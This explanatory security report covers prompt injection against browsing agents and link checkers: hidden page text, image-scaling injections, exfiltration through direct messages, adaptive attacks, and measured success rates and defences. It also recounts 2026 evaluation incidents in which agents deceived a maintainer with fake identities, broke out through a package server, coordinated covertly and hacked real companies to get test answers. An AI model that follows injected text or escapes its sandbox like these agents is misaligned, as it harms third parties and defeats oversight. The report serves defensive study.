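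Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally. It has since stopped the tool from following links in pages it has fetched, so an attacker can no longer build the list of choices one page at a time. The change is a real loss for research, because it also stops an assistant from working through a site by following its links.

A private invoice link in the supplier's email would probably not be in OpenAI's public record, so ChatGPT would ask before opening it, and the user could decline if opening it would use up a one-time link. Anthropic's rule would allow the link once the user pasted the email into the conversation, even though a stranger wrote the email. Neither rule establishes whether the invoice page is safe, because a phishing page can be public and a user can paste a malicious address.

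### What rendering reveals and what it risks

Fetching returns a page's source, which may differ greatly from what a person sees. Anthropic's tool extracts text from web pages and PDF files but does not support pages that scripts assemble in the browser. It therefore avoids the risks of running those scripts but misses the text they produce.

Ramadan and colleagues needed that text to find leaked information, so they opened each page in a browser and waited five seconds. They also used text recognition on some pages to read words inside images. In a test on 10,000 addresses, waiting ten seconds instead of five revealed less than 2% more leaks. However, those pages were not designed to avoid detection, and an attacker who knows the time limit can delay the content past it.

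Rendering also helps a checker find text that people cannot see but that an AI model reads in the source. The page may make words transparent, shrink them to nothing or place them beyond the edge of the screen. Hidden text can also sit in programmers' comments, image descriptions or invisible characters. The checker can work out which text is visible, subtract it from all the text in the source and inspect the rest.

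Chen and colleagues planted changes in pages to test a detector that used this method. It found 97% of the changes, including all the text addressed to AI systems. That result overstates the detector's accuracy, because the planted text used the same kinds of phrases that the detector looked for. On real sites, the researchers had to read the pages themselves to find three of the four cases of agent-only text.

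Hidden text is also common on legitimate pages, in closed menus and in image descriptions for blind visitors, so its presence alone doesn't prove that a page is malicious. Hidden text deserves attention when it gives instructions to an AI system or contradicts what the visitor sees.

Rendering carries the same risk as scanning files, because the display software may contain a flaw. In September 2023, Google fixed a flaw in the library that Chrome used to display WebP images. Attackers were already exploiting it, and many other programs contained the same library. A checker should therefore render untrusted pages in a sandbox, even if it only needs a screenshot.

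The picture can also contain a prompt injection. In August 2025, researchers at Trail of Bits showed that an image could look harmless at full size but show hidden instructions once an AI system shrank it for the model. In one demonstration, Google's Gemini command-line tool sent data from a user's calendar to someone else. The tool had permission to act without asking, and the user never saw the smaller image. The researchers recommended showing users the image the model receives and requiring their approval for sensitive actions.

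In October 2025, the browser company Brave reported a similar weakness in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. When a user asked about a screenshot, text too faint for most people to notice could influence the assistant. Both were demonstrations by researchers rather than known attacks, and the companies may have since fixed the weaknesses. Like Koide and colleagues' tests with faint text, the demonstrations show why deleting hidden text from a page's source is not enough.

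### How Dangerzone makes a safer copy

People often need to read a document more than they need to know whether it is malicious. Dangerzone, a free program maintained by the Freedom of the Press Foundation, meets that need for journalists and others who receive files from strangers. It renders the document in isolation and makes a new one from the picture:

1. The user selects a suspicious PDF, office document or image.
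2. Dangerzone passes the file into a sandbox that has no network access.
3. Inside the sandbox, it converts the file to PDF if necessary.
4. Still inside, it draws every page as a grid of pixels, the coloured dots that make up a picture.
5. The sandbox sends out the size of each page and the colour of each pixel.
6. Outside the sandbox, Dangerzone turns those pixels into a new PDF. It can use text recognition to make the words searchable.
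7. The user opens the new PDF and leaves the original closed.

A malicious document may still exploit the software that opens it in the third or fourth step. If it does, it controls a sandbox that holds no valuable credentials and cannot contact the attacker. The program outside the sandbox never interprets the original file and instead receives a list of colours, which is far simpler than an office document and leaves much less room for an attack. The conversion also removes scripts and macros (small programs inside office documents).

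The design still depends on the sandbox, because malware that can break out of it does not need to pass through the pixels. The new PDF is much safer to open than the original, but malware that controls the sandbox without breaking out can choose which pixels to send, so the PDF can't be trusted to show what the original contained.

The copy also loses any digital signatures, and its links, form fields and spreadsheet formulas stop working. Text recognition can introduce errors, and the new file may be much larger than the original. None of this matters much for reading an invoice, but an accountant who needs to check a spreadsheet's formulas will need another method.

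Dangerzone also doesn't determine whether the original file was malicious. A company investigating an attack would still have to keep that file and examine it, perhaps in a detonation sandbox. The conversion doesn't remove fraud, either. If the invoice lists a criminal's bank account, the safe copy shows the same account number, so the company still has to call the supplier to check it.

Dangerzone's copy protects an AI model less than it protects a person. Dangerzone stops a document from attacking the software that displays it, but the words themselves can still manipulate a model. The copy leaves out comments in the original file and text that exactly matches its background colour. Anything still visible in the pixels can act as a prompt injection, including text too faint for a person to notice, which text recognition may turn back into ordinary text.

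When the checker is an AI, the pixels should therefore go to a model with no tools and no access to private data. Zychlinski recommends a similar division for web agents, in which a model with few privileges reads the untrusted content and passes structured data to the model that plans. For the invoice, the reading model could be limited to returning a supplier name, an amount and an account number, and ordinary software could reject anything in the wrong format. An injection could still make the model return the wrong account number, so the company should compare that number with the one already on record.

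## Browsing agents that read untrusted pages

A model that reads an invoice page without tools or private data can at worst return a wrong answer. A browsing agent can do more harm because the model that reads the page also clicks, types and opens other pages. Its browser is often already signed in to the user's email, bank and employer's systems. If the user asks such an agent whether the supplier's link is safe, the agent makes an active check while it has access to the user's credentials.

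### How a browsing agent works

A browsing agent works in a loop:

1. It observes the page. The browser gives the model the page's text, a screenshot or both.
2. It chooses an action, such as clicking a button, filling in a box or opening an address.
3. The browser carries out the action, as it would for the user.
4. The agent starts again with whatever page results. It stops when the model judges the task complete or reaches a limit.

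*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes how software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and everything the agent has read into one sequence of text before each choice the agent makes. A malicious page read early in a task therefore stays in the sequence and can influence every later choice.

According to Anthropic, browsing makes the problem worse in two ways. An attacker can plant instructions in any page, advertisement, embedded document or script the agent comes across. The agent can also take many kinds of action, including downloading files and submitting forms, all of which an attacker who gains influence over it can misuse.

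### Why keeping sites apart does not help

Browsers have long enforced the same-origin policy, which prevents a script from one origin (roughly, one website) from reading pages from another. A script on a recipe site therefore cannot read the bank balance in the next tab, even though the browser holds the cookies that keep the user signed in to the bank.

The policy restricts scripts on web pages, so it doesn't stop an agent from reading the recipe site and then the bank's, just as the user can. The text of both pages ends up in one conversation. If the recipe page contains an injection, that conversation includes both the attacker's instructions and the user's bank balance.

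In January 2026, Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* described attacks on several browsers with built-in agents and sorted the weaknesses by the direction data moved.

| Data moves | Permission the agent used | What happened in the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| From the open web into the conversation | Reading pages and files | The agent repeated false facts and recommended a company that did not exist |
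| From the user's accounts into the conversation | Opening sites with the user's cookies | The agent read private details from a site where the user was signed in |
| From the conversation into the user's browser and accounts | Signing in, adding to the browsing history | The agent silently signed the user in to an account the attacker controlled |
| From the conversation to the open web | Opening addresses | The agent sent private data where the attacker could read it |

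Most serious attacks combine several of these flows. An injection alone can mislead the user. If the agent can also send requests, the attacker can steal the conversation. If the agent can also open sites with the user's cookies, the attacker can steal from any account the browser is signed in to.

In one demonstration, the attacker only had to send the user a direct message on Instagram. When the user asked for a summary, the agent collected contact names or pieces of other messages and passed them to the attacker. The attacker's text and the private data were on the same site, so a rule that only stopped the agent from reading a second site after the first would not have prevented the theft. Any site that displays other people's writing, including webmail, has this weakness.

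Trail of Bits found that neither the models' training nor the products' restrictions did much to stop attacks. When a browser limited the addresses the agent could open, the researchers got data out through requests involving permitted sites. Many of these browsers also ran versions of Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome, that lacked weeks or months of security fixes. An injection could therefore send the agent to a page that attacked the browser itself.

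The companies had declined to coordinate on disclosure, so the researchers did not name the products. Readers cannot tell which browsers were affected or whether anyone has fixed them. The demonstrations also do not show how often such attacks would succeed.

### Measured attack rates

Anthropic has published more attack success rates than its competitors. In August 2025, when it began testing a Chrome extension that let Claude operate the browser, it reported results from 123 test cases based on 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded in 23.6% of cases without the new safeguards and in 11.2% with them.

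That November, Anthropic tested the extension against a program that tried many known injection techniques and combined them, with 100 attempts in each test environment. The attack success rate was about 1% with improved safeguards and Claude Opus 4.5, the company's newest model at the time. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* notes that even this figure was "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem". The tests and the attackers had changed since August, so the drop from 11.2% to about 1% does not measure how much the product had improved.

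By the middle of 2026, the reported attack success rate had reached zero in one configuration. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios when Anthropic's auto mode was on. Auto mode inspects incoming content for hidden instructions before the model acts on it, and blocks dangerous actions. Without these two safeguards, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time.

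Anthropic repeated the exercise in September with a revised set of 110 browser environments. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports the model's safety tests, describes the design. Professional attackers developed the injections against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic then selected environments in which the agent was certain to encounter the attack, and made ten attempts in each. A program checked whether the agent had done what the attacker wanted.

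Without the safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts (2.64%) succeeded, while none did with auto mode. Anthropic's product always runs at least the first safeguard, so no customer would use the unprotected version.

If all 1,100 attempts were independent, zero successes would still be consistent with a true success rate as high as 0.27%, at the usual 95% confidence level. But the ten attempts at each environment resemble each other. Counting each environment once, as many as 2.7% of similar environments could still be vulnerable. The attackers also had not revised their injections to defeat auto mode, and a determined attacker would try to.

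To prevent misuse, Fable 5.1's developer had added filters that pass requests about hacking or biology to an older model. In the browser test, 21 of the 29 successful attacks came in attempts where this had happened, 20 of them against Claude Opus 4.8. The filters thus made the agent more vulnerable to attack, because the older model was easier to manipulate.

The security company Gray Swan runs a separate benchmark, which it developed with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several AI companies. Its 1,804 attacks come from public competitions and were chosen because they worked on many models. They cover 37 scenarios that involve programming, using tools and operating a computer through its screen. After 15 attempts, attackers had succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 4.8% against Opus 5. The rate was 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant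 model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others.

Fable 5.1's rate was highest, at 4.1%, when it operated a computer through its screen. That task is the closest of the three to browsing, so its rate is the most relevant to a browsing agent. The Claude models ran without their safeguards against injection, while the other companies' models may have had some.

Small changes to such a test can change the results substantially. In July, The Decoder reported a 2.0% rate for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on an earlier version of the same benchmark. The September version added 670 attacks and nine scenarios, and the model's rate more than doubled.

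Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports that it matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test in the document.

Customers of other companies have less published data to rely on. In a mid-2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that OpenAI had published one score, from a test of known attacks on connections to other services. Google had published no injection success rate for its Gemini 3 models. Only Anthropic showed how the rate rose with repeated attempts, and only Anthropic reported a browser test.

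### What a rate of 0.1% means

In May 2026, Anthropic reported that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time, and that an attacker given 100 adaptive attempts succeeded about 5% to 6% of the time. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack after each failure to suit the particular defence. The figures come from a Gray Swan benchmark for agents in general, not browsing agents specifically.

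If every attempt were independent and had the same 0.1% chance, the chance that all of them failed would be 0.999 multiplied by itself once for each attempt. The chance of at least one success would therefore be:

- after 100 attempts, 1 − 0.999^100 = 9.5%
- after 1,000 attempts, 1 − 0.999^1,000 = 63%

The measured 5% to 6% is lower than 9.5%. Rounding could explain part of the gap, because a true rate of 0.05% would also round to 0.1% and give 4.9% after 100 attempts. But other models show a similar gap, and for some of them it is too large for rounding to explain.

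| Model | After one attempt | After more attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | 9.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 | 5.8% |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 | 1.5% |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat. The rows show how repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success, but they can't be used to rank the models because they describe different tests.

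Repeated attempts help an attacker less than the formula predicts because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that an agent is immune in 95 scenarios out of 100 and has a 2% chance of failing on each attempt in the other five. Its average failure rate per attempt is 0.1%. After 100 attempts at each scenario, an attacker will have succeeded in about 4.3% of them, and further attempts can't raise that above 5%.

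The browser test of Fable 5.1 shows this clustering. Its 29 successes affected ten of the 110 environments. If they had been spread at random, they would have affected about 26.

This benefits users whose tasks fall among the resistant scenarios, but it makes the average a poor guide for anyone else. An attacker who finds a weak scenario can return to it or copy the same text to many places. In Anthropic's example, one email sent to a thousand inboxes would compromise every vulnerable agent that summarised it.

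The average rate is still useful for estimating how often an agent will fail across many unrelated pages. The result depends mainly on how many of those pages are hostile. With made-up figures:

- An ordinary user's agent reads 10,000 pages a month, and one of them contains a serious injection. At 0.1%, an attack succeeds about once in 83 years.
- A company runs 5,000 such agents. It can expect five successful attacks a month.
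- A checker opens 1,000 suspicious links a day, and 100 of the pages contain an injection. It can expect a success every ten days.

Over those ten days the checker reads 1,000 hostile pages, so the chance of at least one successful attack is the 63% calculated above. Because a checker looks for dangerous pages, an attack success rate that seems negligible for a shopper may be far too high for a checker.

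### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Many published defences looked better than they were because their designers tested them on a fixed list of attacks. In October 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published *The Attacker Moves Second*. They tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get forbidden answers. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

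Nasr and colleagues tuned their attacks to each defence. Some attacks used automatic search or reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for each improvement, and others came from people in an online competition. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. These defences used better instructions, further training or filters for malicious text to help the model resist injections or to detect them, but did not reduce what the model could reach.

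The study changed how developers test their agents. Anthropic now cites it when warning that fixed sets of attacks can give a false sense of security. In December 2025, OpenAI described an automated attacker that it had trained by reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in its Atlas browser. In one attack the attacker found, the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led the agent to send the user's employer a resignation letter instead.

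In Anthropic's tests on programming tasks, the attack success rate depended heavily on the attacker's strength. Gray Swan supplied an automated attacker called Shade and trained it on 40 test scenarios. Over 200 attempts at each scenario, Shade succeeded 2.68% of the time against Opus 5. A stronger version, which Gray Swan trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93% of attempts on the same scenarios. The safeguard that inspects incoming content reduced this to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario.

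Anthropic considers these conditions very generous to the attacker, because real attackers usually do not know exactly how their target has set up the agent, and each failed attempt may alert someone. This argument is reasonable for a company's private system but weaker for a browser that anyone can install, since attackers can practise on their own copy and approach a victim only once the attack works.

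Practising on a model other than the target seems to help an attacker much less. Hofer and colleagues tested automated attacks on 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, in simulated email, banking, travel and messaging systems. In their best method, one language model wrote an injection, another scored the result, and the first revised the injection. This method succeeded 45.2% of the time against a small open model, Qwen3-4B. Injections developed on small open models did not work on OpenAI's GPT-5.

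Attacks aimed directly at GPT-5 succeeded about 5% of the time. The paper also reports a 30% success rate when the attacker has four independent attempts. Four attempts at 5% each could succeed in at most 20% of cases, so the two figures must measure success differently and do not belong in the table above. GPT-5 is an old model now, but it probably still matters whether an attacker rehearses on the real target or on a substitute.

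### Injected text on the live web

None of these tests measures how often an agent encounters an attack in ordinary use. Google's search for well-known injection phrases, mentioned earlier, gives some idea. Google searched pages archived by Common Crawl, which collects two to three billion pages a month. According to SecurityWeek, Gemini and human reviewers removed the false alarms.

Most of what Google found was crude. daily.dev lists the categories: harmless guidance for AI systems, attempts to improve a site's position in search results, text meant to keep AI agents away, attempts to steal data, and destructive commands. Some pages contained instructions for an assistant to delete every file on the user's computer. Google thought these were unlikely to work. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google as saying it had mostly found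 individual site owners "running experiments or pranks".

Unit 42 drew on data from its parent company's security products and found more purposeful attacks, including the scam advertisement described earlier. Attackers exploited ordinary features such as page summaries, so they did not need direct access to the model.

These findings aren't comparable with the laboratory rates because they measure a different part of the risk. A laboratory rate is the chance that an agent fails once it has met a skilled attack, while a web scan counts pages that contain suspicious text, whether or not any agent reads the pages or follows the text. The chance of harm from a page is the chance of meeting an injection multiplied by the chance that it works, and nobody has published both figures for the same agent.

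The web scan probably misses the attacks that matter most. According to Help Net Security, Google focused on static sites such as blogs and forums and left out social media. A public archive also contains no private email or direct messages, where an attacker can choose a victim. Cloaked pages would show an archive's crawler harmless content. Malicious examples reportedly rose 32%, but without the total number of pages, a user can't work out how often to expect one.

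In the laboratory tests, on the other hand, the agent always meets an attack, often one that has already worked on other models. Most users' agents rarely face attacks of that quality today. That could change quickly, because a working injection is very easy to copy.

### Deployed defences and their costs

The most direct way to protect a user's accounts is to run the agent without access to them. Trail of Bits recommends giving the agent a separate browser that cannot use the user's cookies, history or stored data. This prevents an injection from making the agent read or change anything in the user's accounts. OpenAI included a logged-out mode when it launched Atlas in October 2025, and later advised people to use that mode for tasks that do not need an account.

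A logged-out agent cannot do much of what people want an agent for, such as answering their email or reordering from a shop where they have an account. The user can sign in again inside the separate browser for a particular task, which takes some effort. Even a logged-out agent can be misled, and it can leak anything the user typed into the conversation.

**Limits on sites.** Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents. The browser would keep a list of every site and file whose content had entered the conversation:

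- While the list is empty, the agent may send requests anywhere.
- Once the list contains one site, the agent may send requests only to that site.
- Once it contains two or more, the agent may send no requests at all, because nobody can tell which of them influenced the model.

These rules would stop most theft between sites without relying on the model's judgement, but they would also stop much useful work. An agent could not compare prices in two shops and then buy from the cheaper one. It could not open the invoice link in the supplier's email, because the link leads from the user's webmail to another site. Even with these rules, the agent in the Instagram case could send the stolen data to the attacker through Instagram's own messages.

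In December 2025, Google described a more flexible limit for the agent it was adding to Chrome. For each task, Chrome keeps one list of sites that the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. Before adding a new site to either list, Chrome runs a separate check of whether the site is relevant to the task. This check has no access to the contents of web pages, so text on a page cannot directly influence the result.

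Chrome's approach allows shopping and research across several sites, but the protection depends on a judgement about relevance, which can be wrong. Data can also still move between sites that the task needs. If the user asks the agent to deal with the supplier's invoice, the task may legitimately need both the webmail and the supplier's site, and a criminal may control the latter.

**A separate action check.** Chrome also uses a second model to review each action the agent proposes. This reviewer can reject actions that do not serve the user's goal. It sees the user's request and a description of the action but none of the page's text, so it is much harder to manipulate than the agent. Each review takes extra computing time, and the reviewer will miss some mistakes because it cannot see the page. For example, if the user asks the agent to pay an invoice, the reviewer could approve the payment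 even if the account number on the page belongs to a criminal.

Anthropic's auto mode combines a filter on incoming text with a check on actions. Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat both independently. The two defenses work at different points, but an injection that looks like an ordinary instruction from the site could get past the filter and lead to an action that looks ordinary enough to pass the check.

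*The Agentic Trap* (Soroko, 2026) summarises evidence that filters struggle with such text. In BrowseSafe, a 2025 study that used realistic web pages, the most dangerous injections were bland, well-written sentences that suited the page. Filters did worse on them than on text with obvious warning words, and adding three harmless distractions to a page could sharply reduce the filters' accuracy.

**Confirmation.** Chrome asks the user before the agent makes a purchase or payment, sends a message, signs in with a saved password or visits a sensitive site such as a bank. The agent never sees the saved passwords. Confirmation can stop an attack that gets past every automatic check, if the user reads the question and can tell that the action is wrong.

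Users often do not read confirmation requests. Anthropic found that people using Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission requests. Many of those requests were no doubt harmless, so the figure does not measure how many dangerous actions people approved. Still, it suggests that a browsing agent should ask for confirmation only rarely. Confirming a payment is more useful than confirming every click, because the user can compare the recipient and amount with what they expected.

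Trail of Bits also suggests showing the user the exact text the model receives, much as it did for images, but admits that few people would read a long document this way.

### Whether to use these browsers now

In December 2025 the research company Gartner advised organisations to block AI browsers for the foreseeable future, in a report called *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*. Its analysts were concerned about injections, agents that make expensive mistakes unprompted, and browsers that send the contents of open pages to the developer's servers. Better resistance to injection would not solve the last two problems.

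Soroko would allow the agents but require a person to approve any critical action. He considers the added friction necessary and says companies should not assume that a more intelligent model is more secure. The coding results for Opus 5 support his second point. Anthropic's smaller Sonnet 5 resisted the stronger version of Shade much better than Opus 5 did, with attacks succeeding 19.47% of the time when Sonnet 5 could reason before answering.

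Developers are more confident. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" and was more excited by this than by its scores on other tests. The browser results with auto mode are the best evidence for his view. But Anthropic also says that defences inside the model will never be completely effective and must be combined with others, and OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Neither company promises that layered defences make every task safe.

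Gartner gave its advice before the best of these results came out, and a complete ban now looks too broad for research on public sites when the agent isn't logged in to any accounts. The case for caution is much stronger when the agent can open an employee's mailbox or make payments. An organisation that allows such uses should ask the supplier for results from adaptive attacks on the actual product, including its safeguards. Most suppliers had not published such results by mid-2026.

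Checking suspicious links is one of the worst uses for a signed-in browsing agent. The agent would encounter far more prompt injections than an ordinary user's agent, and almost no part of the check requires the user's accounts. Running the check on the throwaway machine recommended earlier is much safer.

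## Testing a model's dangerous abilities with real tools

So far the checker has judged files, programs and web pages. Before releasing a model, its developer also needs to know how dangerous the model itself is. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do at its strongest, often with product safeguards switched off. To test hacking ability, for example, an evaluator gives the model a computer and a target and sees whether it can break in.

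An evaluator deliberately gives a model the tools for an attack, whereas a malware analyst gives a suspect file as little access as possible. The evaluator then has to keep the attack from affecting anyone outside the test. Between July and September 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and four AI developers disclosed that models under test had acted against real people or organisations.

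### Why evaluators grant so much access

A model that completes a task can do at least that much, so *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes such results as a lower bound on the model's abilities. A failure is much harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the evaluator may have withheld something the model needed. If a developer takes such a failure as reassurance and releases the model with weak safeguards, criminals may discover the ability before the developer does.

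Evaluators therefore try to give the model whatever a capable person misusing it would have, starting with tools. In early tests, AISI (2024) used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. It gave the models a command line and let them run Python code and edit files. Without these tools, a model would have had to guess the result of every command. For harder challenges, AISI added specialist software to match what human contestants use.

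The case for internet access is similar. Human attackers look things up and download programs as they go, so testing a model without a connection puts it at a disadvantage that someone misusing it would not impose.

Evaluators also switch off classifiers, the filters that developers put around a model to block hacking and other misuse. Testing with the filters on measures the finished product. But someone trying to misuse the model may get past the filters, and developers need to know what it can do without them to decide how strong they should be. The amount of protection evaluators remove varies. In its own hacking tests, Anthropic ran models without filters or the usual monitoring but left their safety training in place. It sometimes also tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training.

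These permissions are more dangerous together than separately. Removing the filters lets the model attempt an attack that the finished product would have blocked, and an internet connection lets that attack reach people outside the test.

### The UK institute's July 2026 test

In July 2026, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare a new cyber range, a simulated network for hacking tests, with an existing one. Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems, but the agents could use the open internet, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Internet access and disabled filters were both standard in its cyber tests.

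On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, then reviewed the records. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations since 25 July.

Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to deceive its maintainer. It also tried to persuade other people, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. According to Scientific American, AISI wrote in its technical report that this was the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

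AISI found no resulting harm. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a comparison of that summer's incidents, credits the maintainer, who refused the code, and a member of the public, who opened it only in a sandbox. AISI accepts that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. These figures are a poor basis for comparing the models because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts and material it had left behind.

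AISI attributed the behavior partly to the difficulty of the task and to a mistake in the instructions, which in some runs led the agent to conclude that the task had no solution within the intended limits. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because some agents with correct instructions behaved the same way. Another factor in the technical report, noted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, is that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing online. AISI says it had not been clear that models with safety training needed such instructions.

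AISI had left internet access open so that the agents could download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and now says it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

The institute also warns against reading too much into the case, because it observed a small number of events under very specific conditions and cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It was also uncertain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. As the institute stresses, the public cannot use these models in the configurations it tested, but iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited organisations without the filters built into its generally available counterpart, Fable 5. The lack of filters, one of the two unusual conditions in the test, therefore also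 exists outside testing.

AISI has since stopped allowing internet access by default, and evaluators must now justify it. Its other evaluations already had fine-grained network controls, so it is odd that the hacking tests lacked them. The day after the report came out, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) wrote that he was surprised the institute had run such agents without any network sandboxing. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its work, with tighter network controls, live monitoring and redesigned tests.

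An evaluator who has to justify the access must ask what the connection is for. An agent that needs to download tools does not need to post messages or open accounts. GQ's operators made the same kind of distinction for malware when they let its requests for instructions out and kept its attacks inside. A local server that supplies approved software would have met the need AISI described, but OpenAI had a server like that and its agents still got out.

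### Isolation that failed at OpenAI

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, summarises the OpenAI case in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026). By his account, agents in the company's training and testing systems began looking for a way onto the internet around April 2026. Their only permitted route out was a server that supplied software packages. By late May they had found previously unknown flaws in the server that let them through. They also used it as a shared message board to divide up work. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they obtained credentials for internal systems and searched staff messages.

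OpenAI was slow to respond. An internal team saw an agent posting on the message board in late May and did nothing. The company acted on 4 and 5 July, after heavy traffic from the agents crashed the server, but its repair left a known flaw in the rebuilt machine. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

The agents were working on a hacking test, and Green says they expected to find the answers at Hugging Face. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reached a slightly different conclusion about why they attacked in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on the board and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to learn how the test was scored.

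Safeguards that could not tell investigators from attackers also hindered the response to the incident. According to *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct more than 17,000 events, but the guardrails on leading models blocked its responders' analysis.

### Access that Anthropic left open by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs, and it found three incidents involving six runs. An outside company, Irregular, had built the tests. In each incident, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The instructions did not limit where Claude could look for the flag.

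When Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, it found a real company with the same name, broke into it and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published the malicious package described earlier, which compromised the security company's scanner. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded the target was real.

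In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was unable to abort its task and broke into other organisations' systems. The first review had missed a set of records. A much wider search found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts these cases, in which a model got access by accident, with the UK case, in which the evaluator granted access on purpose. The OpenAI agents did not get access in either of these ways but created it themselves.

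| Case | Permission given | What happened at the boundary | Detection | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Open internet access, with filters against hacking off | No agent tried to break out of the sandbox; the network rules allowed the contact | General security monitoring, within about three days | None found; people refused or isolated the code |
| Anthropic | None intended, with filters off; the model was told it had no internet access | A misconfiguration left the connection open | A later review of records, at least six months late for the earliest incident | Break-ins at several organisations, with stolen credentials, copied user data and deleted records |
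| OpenAI | Access only to a server that supplied software | Agents broke through that server | Staff saw a warning sign in late May and acted in early July | A break-in at Hugging Face and access to OpenAI's own research computers |

Two more developers, Meta and Google, confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN covered Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express covered Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

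The agents with the widest permission did the least known damage. This was partly luck, because a less careful maintainer might have accepted the code. But AISI also caught the problem within days, whereas Anthropic had less reason to watch for outgoing traffic because it believed its tests had no outside connection.

AISI's rate of 10 runs in 122 is about two thousand times Anthropic's rate of six in 141,006. The rates don't show that the UK test was that much more dangerous, because Anthropic's total includes every run in which Claude could have reached the internet, whether or not it tried.

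### Faulty test or faulty model?

In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools. In an alignment failure, the model itself does not act as its developer intended.

There were reasons for this view. Hacking tests often contain realistic details, so a realistic target does not prove that a model has left the simulation. Claude had been told explicitly that it had no internet access. It never pursued a goal beyond the exercise, and the newest of the three models stopped on its own.

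By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and judged the behaviour misaligned in two ways: the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue (biased reasoning), and they kept pursuing the task when this could cause harm (recklessness). Anthropic also regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written in its reasoning.

Researchers got much of the new evidence by restarting a model from a chosen point in the original record, changing what it could see and checking whether it acted differently. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought the targets were fake, signs that they were real should have stopped it. Such signs made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer output without the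 earlier task were much more likely to recognise a real system.

The most encouraging fact from July was that the research model had stopped its attack after realising that the target was real, but in most re-runs it carried on. Opus 4.7's problem was instead that it assumed attacking the company was allowed, even though it knew the company was real. It was much less likely to proceed when given hints that nobody had authorised the attack, so a clear statement of which systems were in scope might have prevented that incident.

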